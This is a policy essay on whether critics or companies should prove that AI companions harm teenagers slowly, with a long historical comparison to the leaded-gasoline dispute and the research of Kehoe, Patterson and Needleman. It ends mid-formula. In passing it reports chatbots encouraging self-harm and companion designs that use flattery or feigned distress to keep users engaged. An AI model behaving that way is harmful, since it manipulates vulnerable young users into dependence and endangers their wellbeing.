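# Who Should Bear the Burden of Proof for Slow-Acting Harms of AI Companions

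## AI companions, slow harm and the burden of proof

An AI companion is a chatbot that can sustain a personal relationship with its user over many conversations. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, and many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Teenagers took up both quickly. The dangers that first drew public attention were sudden, above all suicides that parents blamed on chatbots in lawsuits. A second worry is that harm could build up over years, as children come to depend on a chatbot for comfort, see less of their friends and never quite learn to get along with people. Such harm would be hard to trace to a product, so the dispute is largely about evidence. Should critics have to prove that AI companions harm young people in this way, or should companies have to show that they do not?

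A 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night for five years may benefit, may be little affected, or may be seriously harmed. Nobody knows which, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Someone must still decide now whether the conversations continue and on what terms, since the child will be 19 by the time the five-year result is known. Parents make some of these decisions and the company makes many more, though lawmakers, regulators and courts can overrule the company.

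### What counts as a companion

Memory is much of what distinguishes an AI companion from a search engine. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. They traced the sense of a relationship to three properties: replies that fit what the user has just written, stored details from earlier conversations that give the impression of a shared past, and a steady personality that makes it feel as if someone is there. The software doesn't need to feel anything to have this effect, and some users who knew the chatbot was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief.

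Apps such as Character.AI and Replika are built around these properties, but general chatbots now have them too. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI among the general platforms with companion features. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, counting ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional support (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). His example was Adam Raine, a teenager who began by asking ChatGPT about schoolwork and college, gradually came to confide in it, and later took his own life.

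Defining AI companions by how people use them fits the facts better than listing apps, but it is awkward to write into a rule. A rule that covers only dedicated companion apps misses much of the companionship people get from AI, while one that covers every chatbot that could serve as a companion also covers chatbots used for homework help.

Age limits only partly address the problem. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), OpenAI allowed users aged 13 and over, so the 14-year-old was within its rules. Other services set the limit at 18, but Robb and Mann (2025) objected in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for Common Sense Media, that companion platforms with such limits took users' word for their age.

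### How many young people use them, and for what

People in this debate often mix up how many young people use chatbots at all, how many use them regularly, and how many use them for friendship or support.

In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. Among those aged 13 and 14, the shares were 57% and 24%. But the published question named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai together (Pew Research Center, 2025), so a teenager who used a chatbot only to check algebra answers would have said yes.

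Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once by May 2025. That is higher than the share Pew found using any chatbot that autumn, probably because the surveys were worded differently. Pew asked about current use, while Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever tried a companion. Common Sense Media also defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want," and, as Axios noted, counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. The 72% therefore measures how many teenagers have tried using AI this way, and is little evidence of how many have a chatbot for a friend.

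Regular use is lower, even with "regular" defined loosely as a few times a month or more. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association, puts it at 52% in the same survey, including 21% who used companions a few times a week and 13% who used them daily.

Still fewer teenagers use AI for friendship or support. According to Education Week (2025), about a third of the teenagers in that survey who had used companions had done so for social interaction, and more than one in ten for mental health advice or emotional support. The first group is about a quarter of all teenagers. Similarly, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's autumn survey, 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, compared with 54% for schoolwork.

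Newer surveys have found higher rates of chatbot use for emotional support. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). In Ontario, about 21% of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships, according to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% used AI as a companion.

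The highest figure deserves the least weight. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 respondents to a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in times of stress. According to the charity's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in its programs. The figure also combines looking for company with asking for help before a test.

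*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, is the most useful source on children who regularly confide in chatbots, because it distinguishes them from those who have only tried it. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. Only 5% of users did so daily, or roughly 4% of all the children. Asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 56% of the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Daily confiding is therefore unusual, but 4% of American children in that age range is still more than a million.

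### Emotional reliance, and two kinds of harm

The concern is emotional reliance rather than heavy use alone. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort, closeness or support to a degree that is hard to give up or that displaces other people. Two 14-year-olds may both talk to a chatbot for an hour each night, but one also sees friends after school and wouldn't mind an outage, while the other has stopped answering friends' messages and panics when the service goes down. Namvarpour and colleagues draw on a similar distinction from earlier research, in which use becomes a problem when it has bad consequences, gets out of the user's control or displaces activities the user values.

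Surveys so far capture the slow harms of AI companions poorly. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 20% of young AI users said that a month without AI would be hard, but some of them were surely thinking of homework. A closer measure is whether users agree that AI sometimes "understands me better than most people do." About 11% of young users agreed, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with AI. These answers show what users think of the chatbot, but not whether they see less of other people.

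People fear both acute and slow-acting harms from AI companions. An acute harm is a single injury at a definite time, such as a poisoning or a suicide. A slow-acting harm accumulates over months or years and is visible mainly as a change across many people. Bernstein sorts the dangers of companions into three layers. The first is missing safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm or engages a minor in sexual role-play. The second is design that fosters dependence, such as constant flattery or a show of distress when the user tries to leave. The third is damage to social skills, because a companion that is always available and agreeable gives a child no practice in disagreement or embarrassment. The first layer mostly produces acute harm, and the other two mostly slow harm. The two kinds can overlap, since a child who has come to depend on a chatbot may be more vulnerable in a crisis.

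An acute harm has an identifiable victim, a date and often a chat log, while a slow harm may have none of these. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of 19-year-olds would have no close friend in a world without AI companions, and that companions raise this to 12%. Among a million 19-year-olds, that is 20,000 more without a close friend. None of them could say with confidence that a chatbot was the reason, because 100,000 others would have had no close friend anyway.

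Nobody has shown that AI companions cause slow harms. Reasonable arguments support the hypothesis, but the surveys that link companion use to loneliness don't show which came first. Slow benefits are possible as well. Users in the Reddit posts also described comfort, room to explore who they were, and a place to rehearse hard conversations.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

What should happen while nobody knows? Courts have long had to answer a question of this form, and so have people in ordinary disputes.

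The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. For example, a landlord finds a long scratch in the floor after a tenant moves out and wants to keep part of the deposit. The tenant says the scratch was there from the start, and nobody took photographs. If the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the scratch, the tenant gets the money back, but if the tenant has to prove that the scratch is old, the landlord keeps the money.

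Suppose a photograph does turn up, but it is badly blurred, with something like a mark in about the right place. Whether it settles the matter depends on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The blurred photograph might meet the civil standard but would surely fail the criminal one.

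The burden of proof matters most when there is no evidence, and the standard of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. It is easy to argue about one when the other decides the outcome. The burden is light for a company that must prove its chatbot safe but can do so with a short questionnaire to satisfied customers. It is also light for a critic who only has to show that harm is plausible.

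If neither the lease nor the law has a rule about scratches, the landlord keeps the deposit because the landlord already has it, so the lack of a rule works against the tenant. AI companions are already on children's phones, so the lack of a rule likewise lets them stay there. Until the research is in, a legislature either lets the service continue or suspends it, and neither choice is neutral. If the service continues and the conversations do harm, children bear that harm. If the service is suspended, the company loses its customers, and some children go without any good the conversations would have done.

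### Proof of harm, proof of safety and precaution

Under a proof-of-harm rule, a product stays on sale without restriction until critics show that it causes harm. For leaded gasoline, this became known as the Kehoe rule, after Robert Kehoe, an industry scientist who defended the product on these terms at a 1925 conference. The rule protects useful products from vague fears, but it also lets a harm that takes years to appear continue for at least that long.

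Under a proof-of-safety rule, a maker must show that a product is acceptably safe before selling it, either to anyone or to a given group. The rule requires only acceptable safety because nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone. Bernstein points out that the United States has for decades required drug and device makers to show safety before they sell, while information technology faced no such requirement, and argues that companions should now lose that exemption. Torney made a similar comparison for the senators, citing toys as well as medicines. A government could also demand proof only for users under 18 and leave adults free to use companions.

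The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a serious threat. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and covers cost-effective measures against environmental degradation, so anyone who applies it to chatbots is arguing by analogy.

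A government can follow the precautionary principle without adopting a proof-of-safety rule, though people often treat the two as the same. For example, it could limit minors' nightly hours on companion apps based on early warnings, without requiring the companies to prove anything. As worded in the Rio Declaration, the principle mainly lowers the standard of proof for taking action. It does not specify how strong an early warning has to be, or how much a measure may disadvantage the children who benefit from the product.

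## Leaded gasoline and the rule that critics must prove harm

When doctors began to object in earnest to leaded gasoline, thousands of filling stations already sold it, and the federal government had no power to remove it. The rule that critics must prove harm was never enacted as law. It developed in the dispute that followed, between 1922 and 1926, and held for decades.

### On sale before anyone had tested it

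Tetraethyl lead is a liquid lead compound that dissolves in gasoline. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, dates its discovery as a fuel additive to December 9, 1921, when General Motors researchers found that a few grams per gallon stopped engine knock, the noise an engine makes when its fuel burns far too fast. Knock had kept engineers from selling high-compression engines, which get more work out of each gallon. Other additives also worked, but Charles Kettering, who ran the company's research, explained that iodine had to make up about 3% of the fuel, while tetraethyl lead worked at about one-thirteenth of 1%. His account is in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), a word-for-word record of the meeting where the two sides later argued.

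Lead was well known to be a poison. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* recounts that in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments. The official whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use "should show whether there is a risk to man." His objection already applied the rule that critics must prove harm, three years before Kehoe defended it. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, replied. Midgley conceded that nobody had taken any experimental data, but was confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

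Leaded gasoline first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on February 1, 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, which DuPont manufactured.

The concentrated additive was far more dangerous than the fuel. In late October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked in one part of Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Men had also died at plants in Dayton and at Deepwater, New Jersey. Speakers at the 1925 conference put the total number of deaths between 11 and 15, while Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19.

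New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from animals that had breathed the exhaust. General Motors had paid for the study, and Rosner and Markowitz found that the contract eventually gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve whatever the bureau published. The results did not reassure critics. Ethyl suspended sales on May 5, 1925, after motorists had bought about 300 million gallons.

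### What each side asked for

Cumming opened the conference on May 20 by admitting that no federal law gave the Public Health Service authority over such a product, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities could restrict it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that if gasoline were a food, federal officials would have had full authority over it.

Robert Kehoe was a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before to study the hazards at its Dayton plant. He argued that an additive so valuable for saving fuel could not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions." He said that only facts should count, and promised that the companies would stop selling the fuel immediately if anyone showed it was an actual hazard to the public. He didn't say what would count as proof. No one could have enforced the promise, as Nriagu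 (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, more bluntly called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that abandoning it merely out of fear would be an unheard-of blunder. He argued that only proof of harm should stop its development.

Henderson had no proof of harm, but he could estimate the dose. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he used the fuel's composition to calculate how much lead would accompany it. He estimated that a man who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and he cited an authority who thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning in time. He acknowledged that any lead that stuck in the muffler would lower the dose, but added that many painters and printers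 already carried as much lead as their bodies could handle. According to Rosner and Markowitz, he also predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. In a private letter he wrote that nobody should bring such a substance into general use until it had been proved harmless.

Others at the conference proposed nearly the same rule. M. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, had seen 39 patients with signs of tetraethyl lead poisoning. Some people he examined had lead in their stools but no symptoms, which made him suspect that other cases had gone unnoticed. He suggested treating the fuel as suspect and withholding it until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous." Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead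 over the country each year. He also wanted proof of safety before sales resumed.

Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted companies to prove future chemicals harmless beyond doubt before selling them. But he also said that health officials could not justify acting against a product until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive. In effect, he put the burden of proof on the seller before a product reached the market and on the critics afterwards. This rewards a company for selling first and testing later, though many people find the distinction natural because stopping a sale seems a graver step than delaying one. AI companions, like leaded gasoline in 1925, are already on sale, so under this approach their critics would have to prove harm.

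The defenders also had evidence, mostly an absence of complaints. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, reported a survey in Detroit of 170 men who had handled the additive or the fuel for an average of 11 months. Nine had been ill, but none of the illnesses seemed to come from the fuel. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio had written to health commissioners in 13 cities, and the 11 who answered knew of no harm. Rosner and Markowitz later found letters showing that Hayhurst was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Henderson replied that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would miss this kind of lead poisoning. Doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to recognize mercury poisoning among the town's hatters even when the men's hands shook too much to lift a glass.

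David Edsall of Harvard, who had long experience of lead poisoning, explained why a lack of reported cases proved so little. Only a few people exposed to lead develop the recognizable disease, he said, while many more have anemia, stomach trouble or other vague complaints that nobody traces to lead. He was sure there was a hazard but didn't know how large it was. He thought the only way to find out was to observe a very large number of people living where the fuel was in general use.

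The proof that critics needed seemed to require the sales they opposed. An industrial health official from Pennsylvania asked where the clinical data would come from if nobody made or sold the fuel. Henderson answered that researchers could supply a number of garages without selling to the whole country. That would have been enough to study garage workers, but not to learn how breathing city air for decades would affect everyone else.

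For the conference's vote, Emerson and New York State's health commissioner had drafted a resolution asking for an expert committee and a halt to distribution until the committee reported. Howard objected strongly to the halt. The delegates settled on a sentence praising the Ethyl Corporation's decision to suspend sales temporarily. Leaded gasoline stayed off the market, but the company still controlled that decision.

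### 252 men in Ohio

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven scientists, which reported in January 1926. It had about seven months. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, whom Rosner and Markowitz list by group:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
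| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the first group had used the fuel for two years, nearly as long as anyone could have. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious cases of lead poisoning. The committee concluded in its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that its distribution and use were properly regulated.

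Howell and colleagues acknowledged that this finding was weak. They had studied few people for a short time, and they warned that widespread use might create conditions quite unlike those in Ohio. Even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause recognizable poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases "of a less obvious character." They therefore said the investigation must continue and urged Congress to pay for it.

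The estimate of how much lead people on the street would breathe was even weaker. Kovarik traces it to an Ethyl Corporation test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than the committee had expected.

The wording of the committee's conclusion also mattered. The committee had looked for grounds to prohibit the fuel and found none, which is weaker than finding evidence that it was safe. Nriagu observes that the report never described leaded gasoline as safe, yet the press widely treated it as if it had. Sales resumed in June 1926.

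The promised follow-up never took place in the form the committee wanted. At the 1925 conference, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group allied with labor unions, had asked that the research be paid for only with public money. Nobody objected, though one delegate added that this depended on getting the money. After 1926 the Public Health Service declined to pay for further study. Kehoe explained that since the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should continue the work at its own expense, with the Public Health Service supervising. But the committee had asked for more research because it feared a danger that might appear only later. Kehoe then carried out the studies for the Ethyl Corporation, reported no evidence of a hazard, and went on to run the industry-funded laboratory that dominated American research on lead for some forty years.

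### Why either outcome suited the seller

Alan Loeb, who has written a detailed history of the Kehoe rule, argues that the Ethyl Corporation could hardly lose under it. Nriagu sets out the reasoning. If leaded gasoline had turned out to be harmless, the company would have sold it all along, and the decision to allow it would have looked wise. If it was harmful, the company would still have sold it until the harm was proved, which could take a very long time with a slow poison. The people breathing the exhaust bore the risk.

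The company could therefore prefer the rule without knowing whether the fuel was harmful. It also had little reason to find out quickly. If the fuel was harmful, each year of doubt allowed another year of sales, so an inconclusive study served the company almost as well as one that found no harm.

Loeb's point needs some qualification, because a seller that turns out to have caused harm may face lawsuits or lose the money it put into its plants, and a company that expected such losses would be more careful. That threat seems to have been weak for leaded gasoline. General Motors and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, three years before the geochemist Clair Patterson made the first effective challenge to Kehoe's science.

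Nriagu adds that the rule skewed the comparison of harms and benefits. The benefits were immediate and easy to describe, while the harms were indirect, far in the future and unproven. Kehoe's distinction between facts and opinions gave the benefits full weight and the harms almost none.

The benefits were partly a forecast as well. Howard told the conference that the additive would make a gallon go perhaps 50% further, but this depended on engines the industry had yet to put into production. Nobody asked Howard to prove that drivers would get this saving before it counted in the fuel's favor. If a hopeful estimate from engineers could count as a reason to sell the fuel, Henderson's estimate of the lead in street air should have carried some weight against it.

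The size of the benefit also depended on what drivers would have used instead. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could do the job. Kovarik shows from company papers that General Motors and Standard Oil knew of alternatives, including blends of gasoline with alcohol or benzene. Howard himself told the conference that benzene blends had made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923. Benzene is poisonous too, and guinea pigs in the Bureau of Mines tests had died from breathing its vapor. Still, compared with the next best fuel, leaded gasoline offered less benefit than its defenders suggested.

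### The workers' danger and the public's

The deaths at Bayway had made leaded gasoline a national issue. In response, the companies withdrew some 17,000 small pumps that filling station attendants had used to mix the concentrated additive into fuel by hand, and moved the mixing to bulk depots. Two men had died at the Dayton plant before Bayway, and by August 1924 it already had better ventilation and machinery that kept workers away from the additive. Kehoe reported that of about 100 men who had worked there since then, eighteen had shown symptoms and none had died. Edsall thought 18% was a high rate, though he agreed that manufacture could be made reasonably safe.

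These improvements did nothing about the exhaust. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, told the conference that conditions inside a factory might be controlled, but asked how anyone would control the whole country. Nriagu argues that Kehoe and the industry needed to separate the danger to workers, which better factory practice could remedy, from the danger to the public, which might have led to a ban. The expert committee separated them too. Howell and colleagues noted that the known accidents had all happened in making and blending the concentrated additive, and "threw no direct light" on the danger from ordinary use.

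The committee was right about the toxicology. Poisoning by concentrated vapor in a closed plant is poor evidence of what happens to a child who breathes low levels of dust for ten years. But the deaths had drawn reporters and prosecutors to the subject. After the report, the Ethyl Corporation voluntarily adopted the recommended safety measures for workers, and little remained to keep the danger of long-term exposure in the news.

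Something similar could happen with AI companions. If companies stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, they will have dealt with the main harm alleged in current lawsuits. That would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether years of ordinary use make children lonelier.

Meanwhile, according to Nriagu, the amount of lead used in the additive in the United States grew to more than 100,000 tons a year by the early 1950s, twice the figure that had worried Aub, and to over 270,000 tons by the early 1970s. Between 1926 and 1985, Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in gasoline.

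In 1959 a committee advised the U.S. Public Health Service (1959) on a proposal to raise the maximum dose of the additive from three to four cubic centimeters per gallon. To prepare, its members reviewed the 1925 proceedings and the 1926 report. By then the public had been exposed for more than thirty years, but experts were still consulting a study of men who had used the fuel for two years.

### What can be said for the rule

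The industry's best argument was that nobody can prove a product absolutely safe. J. F. Cole, whose 1975 defense of leaded gasoline Nriagu quotes, complained that critics who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof." No measurement can rule out an effect that nobody yet knows how to detect. Cole argued that society would suffer immeasurably if such ignorance justified strict limits.

This is a good objection to some of what the critics asked for in 1925, because Emerson wanted harmlessness shown "beyond doubt," and few products could meet that standard. Vaughan remarked that cars killed 300 to 350 people a year in Detroit and that nobody had banned them. But the objection doesn't work against a demand for *acceptable* safety, backed by a stated kind and amount of evidence. Cole's complaint about undefined proof also applies to Kehoe, who promised to stop sales once someone had shown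 a hazard but never said how much evidence that would take.

The critics of 1925 also had little data. Henderson's figure was a rough calculation, and the industry had run or paid for most of the experiments, which were themselves poor. In one of Kehoe's experiments, the untreated guinea pigs absorbed about as much lead as the treated ones, apparently because workers had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room. Kehoe acknowledged that the experiment was spoiled and said that his findings on exposed workers were not conclusive either.

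Data were lacking partly because nobody had gathered them before sales began. Henderson told the conference that the companies had approached university scientists about a study in 1922 and dropped the matter when the scientists asked for a free hand. The company's representative answered that it had gone to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead. Under a proof-of-harm rule, missing evidence favors the seller, even when the seller was best placed to collect it.

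A proof-of-safety rule might not have kept leaded gasoline off the market in 1926 either. Sales had stopped, and the men tested by a committee of respected scientists seemed well. An agency willing to accept two years of evidence about working men would probably have approved the fuel. To do better, it would have had to require evidence about children and longer exposure, or make approval depend on the follow-up study that Howell and colleagues had requested.

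## Why slow harm is hard to detect

An agency that had asked in 1926 for evidence about lead's effects on children, or the effects of longer exposure, would have struggled to get it. Scientists can miss even a large harm for decades if it develops slowly. The harm may appear only after a study has ended, and there may be no unexposed people left for comparison. Doctors may count only patients who are visibly ill, and the effect on each person may be too small to notice. All of these problems applied to lead, and most apply to AI companions.

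### Harm that comes after the study ends

Kehoe's main evidence came from balance studies, which compare the lead entering a person's body with the lead leaving it. *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (Kehoe, 1961) describes volunteers who swallowed dissolved lead with their meals. One took an extra milligram a day for about four years, another two milligrams for about two years, and a third three milligrams for four months. All three felt well throughout.

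Kehoe wrote that these doses were harmless "for the period of time represented in the experiments," but he didn't think they were safe. The lead in the first two men's bodies kept rising at an almost constant rate. He thought the man on one milligram would probably have come to disaster in a little over three more years. After four years, anyone who had only asked this man how he felt would have called the dose safe, but Kehoe could see the danger coming because he was also measuring the lead.

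Kehoe was more reassuring about ordinary people, who took in less lead. According to Nriagu, he held that most people reach a balance in which they excrete as much lead as they take in. The geochemist Clair Patterson, in *Lead Pollution*, objected that Kehoe had assumed his conclusion. For example, one of Kehoe's volunteers excreted 8.58 milligrams more lead over about a year than he ate and drank, and Kehoe attributed the surplus to lead the man had breathed in. But the surplus equals the breathed lead only if none of that lead stayed in the body, which was the point in dispute. Patterson added that even a perfect balance wouldn't show that the lead did no damage while it was in the body.

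Delay is at least as serious a problem for AI companions, since nobody has yet used one from childhood to adulthood. Researchers also lack anything like Kehoe's running total. They can ask teenagers about loneliness every year, but nobody knows which changes at 14, if any, predict trouble at 19. Seeing friends less often is a plausible warning sign, but exams or a change of school can also cause it.

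### Nobody left to compare

A study of harm needs people who were not exposed to compare with those who were. Kehoe first looked for them among workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the lead additive, but found lead in their blood too. The pediatrician Herbert Needleman recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that after critics objected that these workers had also been exposed, Kehoe tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City. He found lead in their bodies as well and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. But the farmers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead.

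Patterson measured tiny amounts of lead in rocks to work out their age. He learned how much industrial lead there was because he had to keep it out of his samples. Since he could not find an unexposed person, he estimated how much lead such a person's body would contain.

Patterson estimated natural lead levels from the way living things filter out heavy metals. Relative to lighter metals such as calcium, plants take up less of these metals than the soil contains, and animals retain even less. Patterson observed how much barium, another heavy metal, was filtered out and applied the result to lead. He estimated that calcium is about 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil, 12,000 times in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 times in uncontaminated mammals. By this estimate, a person in a natural environment would carry about 2 milligrams of lead late in life, while the average American carried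 several hundred.

Patterson published the argument in 1965. Caltech's *Lead*, an article in his university's magazine that October, summarized it: average body burdens were about 100 times natural ones, so a typical level of lead in the blood was neither natural nor, for that reason, safe. Patterson placed the average American on a scale between the natural state and acute poisoning:

| State | Lead in blood, micrograms per 100 grams |
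|---|---|
| Natural (Patterson's estimate) | less than 1 |
| Average American in the 1960s | 25 |
| Acute lead poisoning | about 80 |

The average American's lead level seemed to leave a wide margin of safety when compared with that of a poisoned patient, but it was at least 25 times the natural level.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, partly so that readers could see its faults. He argued that human bodies seemed able to adapt to the lead around them. Needleman replies that a few thousand years is far too short for people to have evolved such a defense. Still, Patterson had shown only that the exposure was unnatural. He thought the average American was probably suffering some ill effect from it, but he had no study of people that showed this.

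Researchers can still compare users with non-users, since about a third of American teenagers told Pew in 2025 that they did not use chatbots. But the non-users may have stricter parents, less money or more friends. Other teenagers' chatbot use may also affect them. If half a class spends its evenings with AI companions, the other half has fewer people to call. A study comparing the two halves would miss this loss because both share it.

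Patterson's distinction between normal and typical also matters here. If teenagers in general come to see less of their friends over the next ten years, a psychologist who compares a lonely 15-year-old with other 15-year-olds will find nothing unusual.

### Counting only the sick

Kehoe also believed in an exposure threshold, a level below which no harm occurs. He reported never seeing a child at the onset of lead poisoning with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He was certain that neither children nor adults were poisoned below some such level.

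This may well have been true of the illness Kehoe had in mind, which could involve convulsions or coma and was often fatal in children. Patterson objected that the reasoning was circular. Kehoe counted only the acute illness as lead poisoning, found that it began at about 80, and inferred that children below 80 were unharmed. Patterson thought the acute illness was one end of a continuous range of effects, and that the milder effects would be hard to detect or trace to lead.

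At a 1966 Senate hearing, Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe said that few people would be as certain as he was, and that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. Needleman notes that the Surgeon General had already told the hearing that lower exposures might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women.

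The threshold also affected which children doctors treated. Needleman recalled in *Getting the Lead Out* that when he was a young doctor, the threshold was 60 micrograms, so he would treat a child at 60 but only monitor a child at 59.

If researchers studying AI companions counted only suicides, hospital admissions and diagnosed disorders, they would record a teenager who had gradually stopped answering friends' messages as unharmed. A continuous measure, such as hours spent with friends, avoids this but is harder to interpret. Losing IQ points is clearly bad, whereas spending an hour less with friends each week could be a loss, a relief or a matter of taste. Researchers would have to say in advance how large a change they would regard as harm.

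### Small effects on many people

Needleman looked for damage in children who had never been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, and he wanted to know what children had absorbed when they were younger. Bone stores lead for years, but sampling it is painful. Baby teeth also store lead, and children lose them anyway.

According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, Herbert Needleman and his colleagues recruited first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns between 1975 and 1978. More than 2,100 children handed in at least one tooth. The researchers sorted the children into six groups by the amount of lead in the tooth's dentine. They then compared the 58 children in the top group, who had at least 27 parts per million, with the 100 in the bottom group, who had less than 5.1. Each child took 12 psychological tests, and teachers rated the children's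 classroom behavior on 11 questions, such as whether they were easily distracted.

*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) reported that the children with more lead did significantly worse on a standard intelligence test, three measures of how they processed sounds or speech, and a test of attention. Teachers rated them worse on nine of the 11 questions. None of these children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning, so a rule that counted only clinical illness would have classed them as healthy.

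Something else, such as poverty, could have both exposed children to lead and lowered their scores, so Needleman and his colleagues checked 39 other variables. They found that none explained the differences. Critics later accused Needleman of misconduct, but a federal review found none, according to LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994).

Better evidence came from studies that followed children from birth. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled seven of them, with 1,333 children. After adjustment for other factors, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter (a unit nearly equal to Kehoe's) was associated with an estimated loss of 3.9 IQ points. A rise from 10 to 20 was associated with a further loss of 1.9 points, and a rise from 20 to 30 with 1.1. The loss per microgram was therefore greatest far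 below the level at which Kehoe thought harm began.

Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, disputed this. The pooled analysis relied on children's blood lead at about the time of the IQ test because that measure had the closest link to IQ, and Ernhart suggested that the link might reflect poorly controlled social factors. Nobody can rule this out completely without a randomized trial. But *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* reports that researchers in several countries found the same pattern, with no sign of a threshold. One set of social factors is unlikely to explain the pattern in all of those countries.

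Effects of this size are hard to detect in a small study. Researchers often plan a comparison of two groups with this formula:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *n* is the number of people needed in each group, and *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people vary, and for IQ it is 15 points. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

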